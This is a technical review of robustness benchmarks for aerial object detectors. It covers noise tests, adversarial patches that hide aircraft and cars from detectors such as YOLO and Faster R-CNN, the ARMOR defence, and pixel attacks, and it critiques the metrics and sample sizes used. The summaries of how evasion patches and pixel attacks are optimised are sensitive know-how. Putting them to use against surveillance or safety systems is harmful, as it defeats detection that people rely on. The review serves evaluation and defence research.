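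The detectors include the older one-stage designs SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5 (n, s, m, l and x, from smallest to largest), and the two-stage designs Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Most of the others, such as TOOD and VarifocalNet, are newer one-stage designs. One detector has a transformer backbone, Swin Transformer, and Mei and colleagues use that name for the whole detector.

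The benchmark scores noise attacks by mAP against the true boxes, pasted patches by AP against the detector's own output on clean images, and printed patches by average confidence. Some apparent differences in robustness between these parts therefore come only from the change in metric.

### Noise and weather in DOTA-NN

The noisy test set, DOTA-NN, contains Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and "random" noise, as well as rain, snow and fog, each at five strengths. Mei and colleagues cut the DOTA images into 1024×1024 tiles before adding the noise, whereas He and colleagues damaged whole images for DOTA-C.

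Random and salt-and-pepper noise did the most harm, followed by Gaussian and Poisson noise. Rain, snow and fog did less harm, and increasing their strength also had less effect. Mei and colleagues found no clear difference between one-stage and two-stage detectors, or between convolutional and transformer backbones. Larger versions of YOLOv5 generally did better, although the second-largest sometimes beat the largest.

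Mei et al. call YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 significantly more robust than the rest, judging by mAP on the noisy images. But the same two detectors also lead on clean images, and under snow and Poisson noise the top five detectors are the same as on clean images, in the same order. The ranking is a reasonable guide for choosing a detector for noisy images, but it does not establish that noise lowers YOLOv5's mAP less than that of other detectors, since its lead may come only from its higher score on clean images.

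### Scoring a detector against its own output

To evaluate pasted patches, Mei and colleagues run each detector on the clean images and treat its detections as the correct answers. The clean AP is therefore 100% by definition, and objects the detector missed in the clean images do not count.

For example, suppose an image set contains 100 objects, and a detector finds 60 of them on clean images and 45 of those 60 under attack. Its recall under attack is 45/100 = 45% when measured against the true objects, but 45/60 = 75% when measured against its own detections on the clean images.

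Mei and colleagues justify this method by arguing that an attack should get no credit for objects the detector would have missed anyway. This makes sense for comparing attacks. If two patches leave the same detector with 45 and 30 of its 60 detections, the first patch is weaker under either score, because each score uses the same denominator for both patches. The method also needs no labels, so a tester can use it on any images.

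Comparing detectors is a different matter, because each detector then has its own denominator. Take a set of 40 large and 60 small objects, and two detectors, one of which never finds small objects:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects found, clean | 40 | 40 |
| Small objects found, clean | 0 | 40 |
| Large objects found, attacked | 36 | 36 |
| Small objects found, attacked | 0 | 16 |
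| Recall against own clean output | 90% | 65% |
| Recall against true objects | 36% | 52% |

Detector B finds at least as many objects of each size as detector A, with or without the attack. Yet A looks far more robust when each detector's own clean output is the reference, because A found no small objects even before the attack. rPC and other relative drops have the same weakness. The remedy for all of them is to publish the clean score against true labels alongside the robustness score.

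The reference also includes the detector's mistakes. If the detector labels ten storage tanks as aircraft in the clean images and the patch removes those false boxes, its score falls even though its output has improved. If it detects an aircraft in the altered image that it missed in the clean one, the new box counts as a false positive.

### The AP-PA patches

Some of the patch results come from the group's earlier paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a patch attack called AP-PA and tested it on ten detectors. The group optimised the patches on RSOD, an overhead dataset with 4,993 aircraft in 446 images, to lower the detector's average objectness score across all detections. The patch scales with the aircraft's size and lies either on top of the aircraft or beside it.

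They also pasted patches of random noise onto the aircraft, to measure how much harm comes from merely covering part of the object. The table gives AP in percent for five of the ten detectors, each attacked with the patch computed on that same detector:

| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
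| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 |

The random-noise control matters most for SSD, whose AP falls by 75 points under its AP-PA patch and by 24 under random noise alone. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 87.86 points, is the difference between YOLOv2's score with random noise (94.19) and with the AP-PA patch (6.33). Measured from the clean score of 100, the drop would be 93.67.

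Lian and colleagues saw no need for this control when the patch lies beside the aircraft, because it then covers nothing. But a square of noise there still changes the background, and the group's later attack relies on how much detectors use the background. Without that control, the last column doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern and how much from having any bright square there.

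The measured robustness of YOLOv5n depends heavily on where the patch is placed. YOLOv5n keeps 84% of its AP with the patch on the aircraft but only 39% with the patch beside it, so testing only the first placement would have made it look robust.

The 84% also overstates YOLOv5n's robustness. Lian and colleagues tried every patch on every detector, and seven of the nine patches computed on other detectors harmed YOLOv5n more than its own did. The one computed on YOLOv3 lowered its AP to 75%. An attacker with full access to YOLOv5n could use that patch too, so if a detector scores higher under a white-box attack than under a transfer attack, the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been.

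The resolution of the pattern can also change the result. The patch computed on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 69% at 50×50 pixels but only 15% at 150×150. Swin Transformer's own patch worked better at the coarser resolution, leaving an AP of 74% rather than 86%. Lian and colleagues used 50×50 in the rest of their tests because they reasoned that simple patterns lose less when printed. That is sensible for a printed attack, but in some of the digital tests the same method could have lowered AP much further with a finer pattern.

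### Eighteen aircraft at 1:400

The physical results come largely from *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the contextual background attack. A CBA patch surrounds the aircraft instead of covering it. In the physical test, the aircraft stood on a printed sheet whose pattern filled the area around its outline. The comparison attacks were AP-PA, with patches on and beside the aircraft, and a patch that Thys and colleagues designed in 2019 to hide people from surveillance cameras.

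The test uses 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400, which makes a 38-metre airliner about 9.5 centimetres long. Each detector's score is its average confidence over the 18 aircraft. An aircraft detected with a confidence below 0.2 counts as missed and scores zero. Mei and colleagues note that detectors usually run with a threshold of about 0.45, so an aircraft missed in this test would also be missed in normal use.

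Printing and photographing a patch, unlike pasting it into a file, tests whether its pattern survives changes in colour, lighting and viewing angle. But there is almost no air between the camera and the tabletop, so the test leaves out the haze between a satellite and a real aircraft. It also avoids the practical problem of size, since a full-scale CBA sheet for that airliner would be about 40 metres across.

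The CBA patch was also placed differently in the two tests. In the physical test it lay under the aircraft, but in the digital test it lay beside them, because the outline in the patch would not fit the many aircraft types in the images. This probably explains why CBA was much more effective in the physical test. When the patches were both computed and tested on SSD, AP-PA on the aircraft lowered AP to 22% in the digital test, compared with 40% for CBA. In the physical test, average confidence was 0.246 with AP-PA and 0.000 with CBA. To check that CBA's advantage did not come only from the patch's size and position, Lian and colleagues laid AP-PA patterns under the aircraft in the same way, and the detections barely changed.

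### What average confidence can support

Average confidence depends on both the number of aircraft found and the detector's confidence in each one. With AP-PA patches on the aircraft, FSAF, one of the newer one-stage detectors, found 17 of the 18 and scored 0.588. YOLOv5n found only 16 but scored 0.704, because its confidence in those it found was higher. SSD scored 0.246 and found nine aircraft, only three of them with a confidence above 0.5.

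Detectors also differ in their typical confidence. On the clean scene, Cascade R-CNN averages 0.999 and the one-stage detector ATSS averages 0.710, so ATSS starts almost 0.3 lower before any attack. AP avoids this problem because it uses confidences only to rank boxes. Unlike average confidence, it also counts false boxes.

With 18 aircraft, a single miss can lower the average by up to 0.056. AP-PA patches beside the aircraft lowered Cascade R-CNN's score from 0.999 to 0.934, mostly because it missed one aircraft. With patches on the aircraft, FSAF missed only that same aircraft, and YOLOv5n, FreeAnchor and RepPoints also missed it. Something about that aircraft or its position made it easy to hide, so neither the 18 results for one detector nor the results for different detectors are independent trials.

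Even if the trials were independent, the uncertainty would be large. If a detector finds 9 of 18 aircraft, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 26% to 74%. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 15%. The test is therefore enough to show that CBA is much stronger than AP-PA against Cascade R-CNN, where the scores are 0.000 and 0.911, but not to rank detectors whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

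### Reading the transfer tables

For each attack, Mei and colleagues computed one patch on each of the twenty detectors and tried it on all of them. Here are a few cells from the physical CBA table. Each row is the detector on which they computed the patch, each column is the detector they tested, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Patch computed on | SSD | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5m | VarifocalNet |
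|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SSD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.343 | 0.039 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.037 | 0.264 | 0.518 | 0.383 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.814 | 0.677 | 0.892 | 0.728 |
| YOLOv5m | 0.028 | 0.336 | 0.422 | 0.016 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.210 | 0.382 | 0.663 | 0.438 |

A transfer score depends heavily on the detector used to train the patch. YOLOv5m scores 0.343 against the patch trained on SSD and 0.892, almost its clean score, against the patch trained on YOLOv2. Mei and colleagues suggest that a weak detector such as YOLOv2 gives the attack too little to learn from. A study that tested YOLOv5m with only one of these patches could find either high or low robustness to transfer attacks, depending on the patch.

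Mei and colleagues write that the CBA patch computed on YOLOv5n leaves every detector with an average confidence below 0.208, but their full table gives 0.391 for YOLOv5m.

Of the four detectors in the table, only SSD has its lowest score in the white-box case, where row and column are the same detector, although all four should. Faster R-CNN scores 0.264 against its own patch and 0.000 against SSD's. VarifocalNet scores 0.438 against its own patch, and 17 of the 19 patches computed on other detectors lower its score further. With the patches from YOLOv5n, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5x, it detects none of the 18 aircraft.

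### Seven noises, four attacks and many winners

Mei and colleagues summarise the benchmark in a table of the five most robust detectors under each condition, with the five sizes of YOLOv5 combined into one entry. These are some of its rows:

| Condition | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer | Cascade R-CNN | FoveaBox |
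| Snow | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer | Cascade R-CNN | FoveaBox |
| Gaussian noise | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | VarifocalNet | FoveaBox | TOOD |
| Thys patch | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | FreeAnchor |
| AP-PA on aircraft | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 | Swin Transformer | YOLOv3 |
| AP-PA beside aircraft | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
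| CBA | VarifocalNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | ATSS | Swin Transformer |

The detectors' order hardly changes between clean images and snow, but it changes completely between clean images and attacks. This is only weak evidence that accuracy protects a detector against weather and not against patches, because the table's first three rows rank detectors by mAP on DOTA, while the last four rank them by average confidence on the scale-model aircraft, with each detector tested on its own patch.

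The row for AP-PA beside the aircraft mostly reflects how confident the detectors are in general. All five detectors in the row are among the six with the highest confidence on the clean scene. SSD and YOLOv5n each keep about 93% of their clean confidence, but SSD is fourth with 0.929 and YOLOv5n is well outside the top five with 0.764. The first four detectors are within 0.039 of each other, which is less than the effect of missing one aircraft.

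The four attack rows use the same score, so the differences between them are more informative. Cascade R-CNN ranks first with AP-PA patches on the aircraft, and FreeAnchor ranks second under AP-PA in both patch positions, but neither detects anything under CBA, the stronger attack. Robustness to one patch therefore does not necessarily carry over to another, and testing only AP-PA would have made both detectors look like good choices.

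A more basic fault in the CBA row is that VarifocalNet ranks first because the patch computed on it happened to be poor. Three other patches from the same table reduce its score to zero. The row also omits YOLOv5, although YOLOv5m's white-box score of 0.422 would have put it second.

A fairer ranking would use each detector's lowest score under any of the twenty CBA patches, because the score under any one attack is only an upper bound on the detector's worst-case score. YOLOv5m then comes first with 0.343, and no other detector scores above about 0.11. VarifocalNet drops from first place to joint last. Eighteen aircraft is a small sample, but a gap of more than 0.2 amounts to at least four of them.

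### Aircraft are large targets

All the patch tests concern aircraft, which are much larger than most vehicles in overhead images. At 0.81 metres per pixel, the 38-metre airliner fills a box of about 2,000 pixels, which COCO defines as "medium", while a car covers about 12 pixels. DOTA-NN includes every DOTA class, even small vehicles, but Mei and colleagues do not report its results by object size.

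The difference affects the attacks as well as the detectors. If a patch takes up a quarter of the object's box, it is about 23 pixels wide on the airliner and less than two on the car, too few to show any pattern. Lian and colleagues also note in *CBA* that a camera can hardly capture the pattern of a tiny patch, and that a larger one would cover the target. A detector might therefore still find a car with an AP-PA patch only because the camera cannot resolve the patch. A change to the image file has no such limit and could still easily hide the same car.

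Scoring a detector against its own output also distorts comparisons more when the objects are small. Most detectors trained on DOTA probably find the great majority of large aircraft, so their denominators are similar and their digital scores can be compared with some caution. Detectors differ much more in how many small vehicles they find on clean images, so a detector that misses most of them could rank first under this scoring rule.

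## Patch tests on cars filmed from above

Researchers have also tested patches outdoors on real cars, which are much smaller targets than aircraft. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches, placed them on and around three cars, and filmed the cars from a tall building and a drone. Two studies from 2026 reuse their street scene, which means that much of the evidence in this area comes from a single street.

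### Three cars outdoors

Du and colleagues collected 843 images of a street from a height of 40 metres and 565 images of a car park from 60 metres. They computed the patches on 780 of the street images and 500 of the car park images, and kept the remaining 63 and 65 for testing. Their detector was YOLOv3, trained on COWC, a set of overhead images of cars. One kind of patch was a 1,189×841 mm sheet for the car's roof. The other was a set of three 3.2-metre strips for the ground around the car.

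They first pasted the patches into the test images and measured the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If s is a car's objectness score without the patch and s′ its score with it, AORR is the mean of (s − s′)/s over the cars that the detector found in the clean images. A car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 contributes 67%. The digital tests of Mei and colleagues also counted only cars found in the clean images.

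The optimised roof patches had an AORR of 71% on the street and 88% in the car park. Control patches of random noise on the roof had 29% and 51%, so much of the effect comes from having any sheet there.

Outdoors, nobody can film the same moment with and without a patch. Du and colleagues therefore took a car's mean objectness in frames with the patch and divided it by the mean in separate frames without one. Lower ratios mean a stronger attack. These are the results for stationary cars:

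| Scene | Car | Light | Roof patch | Strips on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street | Grey | Shade | 0.255 | – |
| Street | White | Sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street | White | Shade | 0.197 | – |
| Car park | Grey | Sun | 0.509 | – |
| Car park | White | Sun | 0.746 | – |
| Car park | Blue | Shade | 0.208 | – |

On the street, the roof patch also worked on moving cars, with ratios of 0.343 and 0.286. The strips were the stronger attack when pasted into images digitally (81% against 71%), but outdoors they were weaker than the roof patch on both cars that had them.

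In the outdoor test, Du and colleagues filmed bare cars and cars with optimised patches, but no car with a printed sheet of random noise as a control. The missing control hardly matters for the street results, where roof patches lowered objectness by 66% to 80%, far more than the 29% reduction from random noise pasted into images. In the car park, the patches lowered objectness by only 25% for the white car and 49% for the grey car, while pasted random noise lowered it by 51%, so an ordinary sheet of paper might have had as much effect on those two cars.

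### Simulated weather and two opposite answers

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital test on the street scene, again with YOLOv3. Their table of outdoor results reproduces figures from Du and colleagues, whom they credit, so it does not add a second outdoor test.

Both studies tested whether optimising a patch under simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes makes it stronger. Du and colleagues found that it makes the patch weaker, as measured by both AORR and AP. Woo and Lee also conclude that simulated weather does not help, but their two metrics disagree. The table shows their results on test images without added weather. Cars are the only class, so mAP equals AP.

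| Position | Patch | mAP | AORR |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 56.2 | – |
| Roof | Random noise | 20.0 | 29.1% |
| Roof | Optimised | 6.0 | 72.6% |
| Roof | Optimised with weather | 4.1 | 53.8% |
| Around the car | Random noise | 27.3 | 20.7% |
| Around the car | Optimised | 7.5 | 85.5% |
| Around the car | Optimised with weather | 4.9 | 79.4% |
| Both sides | Random noise | 39.7 | 15.7% |
| Both sides | Optimised | 10.9 | 67.4% |
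| Both sides | Optimised with weather | 5.5 | 66.5% |

In all three positions, simulated weather makes the patch stronger by mAP and weaker by AORR. The same happens when Woo and Lee add weather to the test images, but the six comparisons involve only three pairs of patches, and repeating the optimisation gives somewhat different results. For the roof patch with simulated weather, Du and colleagues measured an AORR of 60% and Woo and Lee measured 54%. The one-point gap for the side patches is therefore not meaningful, and the six-point gap for patches around the car is doubtful. Only the roof patch has a clear gap in AORR in both studies. The mAP results contradict what Du and colleagues found with AP, and neither group explains why.

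The results for random patches also cast doubt on Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised pattern causes most of the loss in accuracy. On the roof, random noise lowers mAP by 36 points, and the optimised patch lowers it by 50. Random noise therefore does about 70% as much damage as the optimised patch when measured by mAP, and 40% as much when measured by AORR.

Random strips lower mAP by 29 points even though they lie on the ground around the car. This suggests that Lian and colleagues should have included a random-noise control when they tested patches beside aircraft.

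### The ARMOR defence

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used the same 843 street images to test a defence for sites with little labelled data. They trained on the first 780 frames and tested on the remaining 63. ARMOR starts from a YOLOv3 already trained on COWC and trains it further in three phases. The first phase uses ordinary street frames. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector learns to rely on the car and not the background. The third mixes blacked-out and whole frames. Random-noise patches on the cars train the detector to recognise cars with covered roofs.

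Wang and colleagues tested each detector on clean frames and with three roof patches. A random-noise patch served as the control. They computed a transfer patch on the original COWC detector, which had never seen the street. They also computed a defence-aware patch with full access to the defended detector. The main score is mean confidence, the average objectness over all labelled cars, and they report AP next to it. The table gives mean confidence first and AP second:

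| Detector | Clean | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COWC training only | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.19 | same patch |
| Street frames | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.27 |
| Street frames with simulated weather | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
| ARMOR without its last phase | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

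With the random patch, ARMOR's mean confidence falls only from 0.92 to 0.87, the smallest drop of any defence tested. But this is a weak test of ARMOR, which had trained on patches of this kind, and the optimised patches are a better one.

Wang and colleagues also tested three published defences by adding them to a detector trained on images of the street. PAD looks for patches and masks them, SHIELD compresses the image as a JPEG, and randomised smoothing combines detections from many noisy copies. Against the defence-aware patch, every alternative to ARMOR had a mean confidence between 0.14 and 0.30.

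The comparison is uneven because the patch used against those three defences was computed against the undefended street detector they were added to. Only ARMOR was tested with a patch computed against itself. A patch aimed directly at PAD or SHIELD could only lower their worst-case scores further, so this difference doesn't explain ARMOR's lead.

Wang and colleagues then changed the attack on ARMOR in five ways, one at a time. ARMOR's mean confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.48, and was lowest when the search started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch. The headline figure of 0.62 therefore overstates ARMOR's worst-case confidence, and combining several changes might lower it below 0.48.

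In a street test with a printed transfer patch, mean confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR, 0.38 for the street detector with simulated weather, and 0.01 for the original detector. Like the outdoor tests of Du and colleagues, this test did not include a printed random patch. The clean scores reported with these figures are identical to those from the 63 test frames, so the patched and clean cars probably come from different recordings.

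In a test of motion blur with three palm-sized model cars, ARMOR's mean confidence without a patch was lower than the street detector's, at 0.65 against 0.95. With the patch, ARMOR's mean confidence was 0.59 and the street detector's was 0.23.

### Why AP and mean confidence disagree

By mean confidence, ARMOR is more than four times as good as the street detector with simulated weather under the defence-aware patch (0.62 against 0.14). By AP, the two are almost equal (0.97 against 0.95). Both figures can be right, as a small example shows. Take four cars and a few false boxes:

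| | Confidence in the cars | Confidence in false boxes | AP | Mean confidence | Cars found at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.96, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 4 |
| Every confidence halved | 0.48, 0.46, 0.45, 0.42 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Four false boxes added | 0.96, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84 | 0.97 (four times), 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 4 |

Halving every confidence does not change the ranking of the boxes, so AP stays the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 now misses every car. The added false boxes halve AP but do not affect mean confidence.

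The ARMOR results include both cases. The street detector with simulated weather resembles the second row, because the patch pushes the cars' scores far below 0.5 but leaves most of them ranked above the false boxes. ARMOR without its last phase resembles the third row. After training on blacked-out frames, it puts many false boxes on the background, and its AP is 0.64 even on clean frames. Judged only by its mean confidence under attack, 0.59, it would seem nearly as good as the finished defence.

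An AP of 0.95 suggests that an operator could recover most of the cars on this street by lowering the threshold. But the test images all show the same background, which was also in the training data and where the detector produces few false boxes. On another street or in other weather, a threshold low enough to detect cars with a confidence near 0.14 might also produce many false detections.

For an operator, the most useful figures are recall and the number of false boxes at a threshold fixed beforehand on clean images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report recall in this way for missing people. Du and colleagues report a similar measure, the normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector finds the patched car divided by the share in which it finds the car without the patch. They plot this rate over a range of thresholds, so the result does not depend on choosing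 one.

### What 63 frames can show

Neighbouring frames from a fixed camera are nearly the same picture. If a shadow makes a parked car hard to detect in one frame, the same car will be hard to detect in the next, which therefore adds almost no new information. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sightings, m is the number of sightings per car, and ρ is the correlation between sightings of the same car. Suppose the 63 frames contained three parked cars, each visible in 21 frames, with a correlation of 0.9. The effective sample size would be 63 / (1 + 20 × 0.9) = 3.3, or about one per car.

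The strength of a perfect detection score as evidence depends heavily on the number of independent trials. If a detector finds the car in 63 trials out of 63, its true miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If it finds the car in three out of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

The outdoor films of Du and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. Their 7,351 frames amount to less than five minutes of film at 25 frames per second and show three target cars. In the sun, the white car's ratio was 0.285 on the street and 0.746 in the car park. Filming ten more cars might explain that difference, but thousands more frames of the same car in the same place would not.

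The test frames in the ARMOR study come directly after the training frames, so the detectors were trained on the same street from the same angle, and perhaps on some of the same cars. That suits ARMOR's purpose of protecting one camera at a known site. But even a fixed camera has to work in other seasons and with other traffic, so a test set from a different day would have been a better check.

Each attack also used a single patch for all 63 frames. The five changes to the attack moved ARMOR's mean confidence by up to 0.14. That is far more than the standard error of ARMOR's 0.62, which would be 0.025 if the frames were independent and held one car each.

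In the 63 frames, ARMOR beats the alternatives on this street against these patches, and the gap of 0.32 is too large to come from a few odd frames. Results from a second site give some support. In 541 drone images of a car park, ARMOR had a mean confidence of 0.71 under its defence-aware patch. The street-style detector, retrained for the car park, had 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the same kind of detector on the street. Confidence can therefore differ as much between two sites as between two defences, and two sites are too few to estimate how ARMOR would do at a third.

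### Separating the pattern from the covering

A detector may miss a patched object because of the patch's pattern, because the patch hides part of the object, or because it would have missed the object even without the patch. Two studies from 2026 propose ways to separate these causes, but they tested people, road signs and household objects at ground level, not overhead images.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, give every person a plain grey patch of the same size and position as the adversarial one. They count the attack's successes only among people the model still detects with the grey patch. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, report attack gain separately for each range of viewing angles and distances. Attack gain is the failure rate with the adversarial patch minus the failure rate with no patch.

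Suppose a detector looks at 100 cars. It misses 10 when they are bare, 40 under a grey patch and 70 under the adversarial patch, and each group of missed cars includes the one before it. The same attack then has four different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Attack gain over bare cars | 70% − 10% | 60 points |
| Gain over the grey patch | 70% − 40% | 30 points |
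| Success among cars found under the grey patch | (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) | 50% |

Attack gain excludes ordinary failures, but it still includes detections lost because the patch covers part of the car. Subtracting the result for a grey patch removes those too, but it understates the attack when the grey patch already hides many cars, because only 60 cars remained for the attack to hide. Liang and colleagues choose the conditional rate for this reason.

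The conditional rate also has a drawback, because each model is scored on a different set of images. On 999 street images, one of their models detected the person under the grey patch in only 305. Its score therefore describes the easiest third of the images, while a better model's score also includes harder ones. Publishing the number of images used for each rate, as Liang and colleagues do for the smallest sets, lets readers see this difference.

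The confidence threshold affects the conditional rate too. For Grounding DINO Tiny, a detector that takes text prompts, the rate was 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1 and 81.2% at 0.4. YOLO-World's rate rose only from 11.1% to 23.1%, so which of the two looks more robust depends on the threshold.

In overhead images, the choice between a grey and a random-noise control patch may also matter. A small patch of fine noise blurs towards grey when seen from 60 metres, but coarse noise remains a bright, unusual pattern that might interfere with detection. A grey sheet on a grey car may be almost invisible. Testing both would show how much the baseline depends on the control.

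Yuan and Zhang also show why it helps to report results by view. They photographed printed patches on seven objects, about 305 images per object, and compared the results with patches pasted into rendered images of the same scenes. Overall, the real patches fooled an image classifier in 45% of views and the pasted ones in 52%, but these averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. At distances under one metre and angles of 45 degrees or more, the real patches succeeded in 0.2% of views and the pasted ones in 60%. Beyond three metres, pasting understated how often the attack worked.

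Pasting should distort a roof patch less when the camera is directly above the car and sees the patch almost face-on than when the camera is on a balcony and sees the roof at an angle. Yuan and Zhang's results are a good reason to report street tests by viewing angle, though they don't show how large the error is for cars.

### Defence rankings that change with the metric

The largest comparison of patch defences also concerns people at ground level. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Its 94,000 images were made by pasting 94 patches into photographs, with 1,000 images per patch, so they vary mostly in their patches rather than their scenes.

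For nine of the defences, Zheng and colleagues report both the mean AP50 for people and the minimum, which is the worst result in their tests. Without a defence, the mean was 30.7. Five of the nine are enough to show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Defence | Mean AP50 | Minimum AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
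| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three defences are nearly tied on the mean but up to 15 points apart on the minimum, where PAD and NAPGuard also swap ranks. The minimum deserves more weight because an attacker can choose the patch. The mean also includes attacks that barely work. Zheng and colleagues examined five attacks more closely and found that, under one natural-looking patch, the AP for people was still 73 with no defence. Even a defence that did nothing would score well against that patch.

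The ranking of defences depends on the metric. Some earlier studies rated defences by how accurately they locate the patch. NAPGuard is best at this and NutNet is only average, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In a test with printed patches and 540 photographed frames, several defences overtook PAD because it often mistook people for patches and masked them.

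Adaptive attacks change the ranking of the defences again. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC, which detects and removes patches, failed easily once the attacker took it into account, while PAD, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well. However, three of those four have the lowest mean AP of the nine defences under ordinary attacks, so they had less AP to lose, and a small drop does not mean their scores are high.

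Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a large segmentation model that makes the attack hard to optimise, and DIFFender's resistance to randomness. Both attacks may have failed because their search was too weak, so a better adaptive attack could still break either defence.

PAD also did poorly on the cars in the ARMOR study. Under the transfer patch, mean confidence with PAD was 0.48, and in one example image it masked only one of two patches. This does not necessarily mean that PAD works worse from above, because Zheng and colleagues scored it by AP and Wang and colleagues mainly by confidence. On the same street, the detector with simulated weather had an AP of 0.99 under the transfer patch without a patch defence, so PAD could hardly have raised its AP.

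## Pixel-attack papers on DOTA and DIOR compared

Papers on pixel attacks often report that an overhead detector's mAP falls from about 80 to below 5. The settings differ a great deal between papers, so these results may not be easier to compare than patch results, even though most of the papers use mAP and public datasets.

Four recent papers propose pixel attacks. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LGP, which hides objects from the detector by changing pixels mainly on and around them. *FFA* (2024) presents foreground feature approximation, which makes objects look like background to the detector's backbone. *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation* (Dai, 2024) introduces ADM, which adds a term to the attack's loss to distort the shape of predicted boxes. *AdvYOLO*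 (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built solely to compute transfer attacks on other detectors. That paper uses NWPU VHR-10, a set of 800 overhead images with ten classes, and HRSC2016, a set of ship images, rather than DOTA or DIOR.

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, propose a defence, which they tested on DIOR. The table sets it beside the four attacks:

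| | LGP | FFA | ADM | AdvYOLO | DIOR defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | DOTA 1.0 validation set | 1,500 tiles from DOTA, split not stated | 1,173 from DIOR's validation set | 160 from NWPU VHR-10, 453 from HRSC2016 | DIOR, split not in the abstract |
| Tile or input size | not stated | 1024×1024 | not stated | 640×640 | not in the abstract |
| Boxes | rotated | rotated | upright | upright | not in the abstract |
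| Detector scored below | Oriented R-CNN | Oriented R-CNN | YOLOv4 | seven YOLO models | not in the abstract |
| Budget ε | none | none | 6 | 20 | not in the abstract |
| Step size | learning rate 0.1 | learning rate 0.1 | 1 | 1 | not in the abstract |
| Step count | 50 | 50 | 10 | 25 | not in the abstract |
| Access | white-box | white-box | white-box | transfer | white-box and black-box |
| IoU threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | not stated | 0.50 to 0.95 | not in the abstract |
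| Clean mAP | 83.3 | 84.1 | 71.7 | above 87 | "high" |
| Attacked mAP | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 67.5% lower on NWPU VHR-10 | not in the abstract |
| AP by object size | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not in the abstract |
| Repeated runs | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not in the abstract |

### Attacks without a budget

LGP and FFA set no limit ε on how much a pixel may change. They add a penalty to the quantity that the attack minimises:

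λ₁ · (attack loss) + λ₂ · (difference between the original and altered images)

LGP uses λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. A pixel can change by any amount, as long as the gain for the attack outweighs the penalty.

LGP first picks about ten of the detector's raw boxes for each labelled object, five with the highest IoU and five with the highest confidence. Without this step, the attack would mostly target objects with many raw boxes. LGP then simultaneously pushes the chosen boxes towards the wrong size, the wrong place and the label "background". The penalty on pixel changes is lower near the objects, so most of the changes end up there.

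FFA overlays ten training images to make a blend in which no object is recognisable. Wherever the detector finds an object with confidence above 0.75, the attack alters the pixels until the backbone's early features resemble the blend's at the same place. It also uses the detector's predictions, but gives them less weight.

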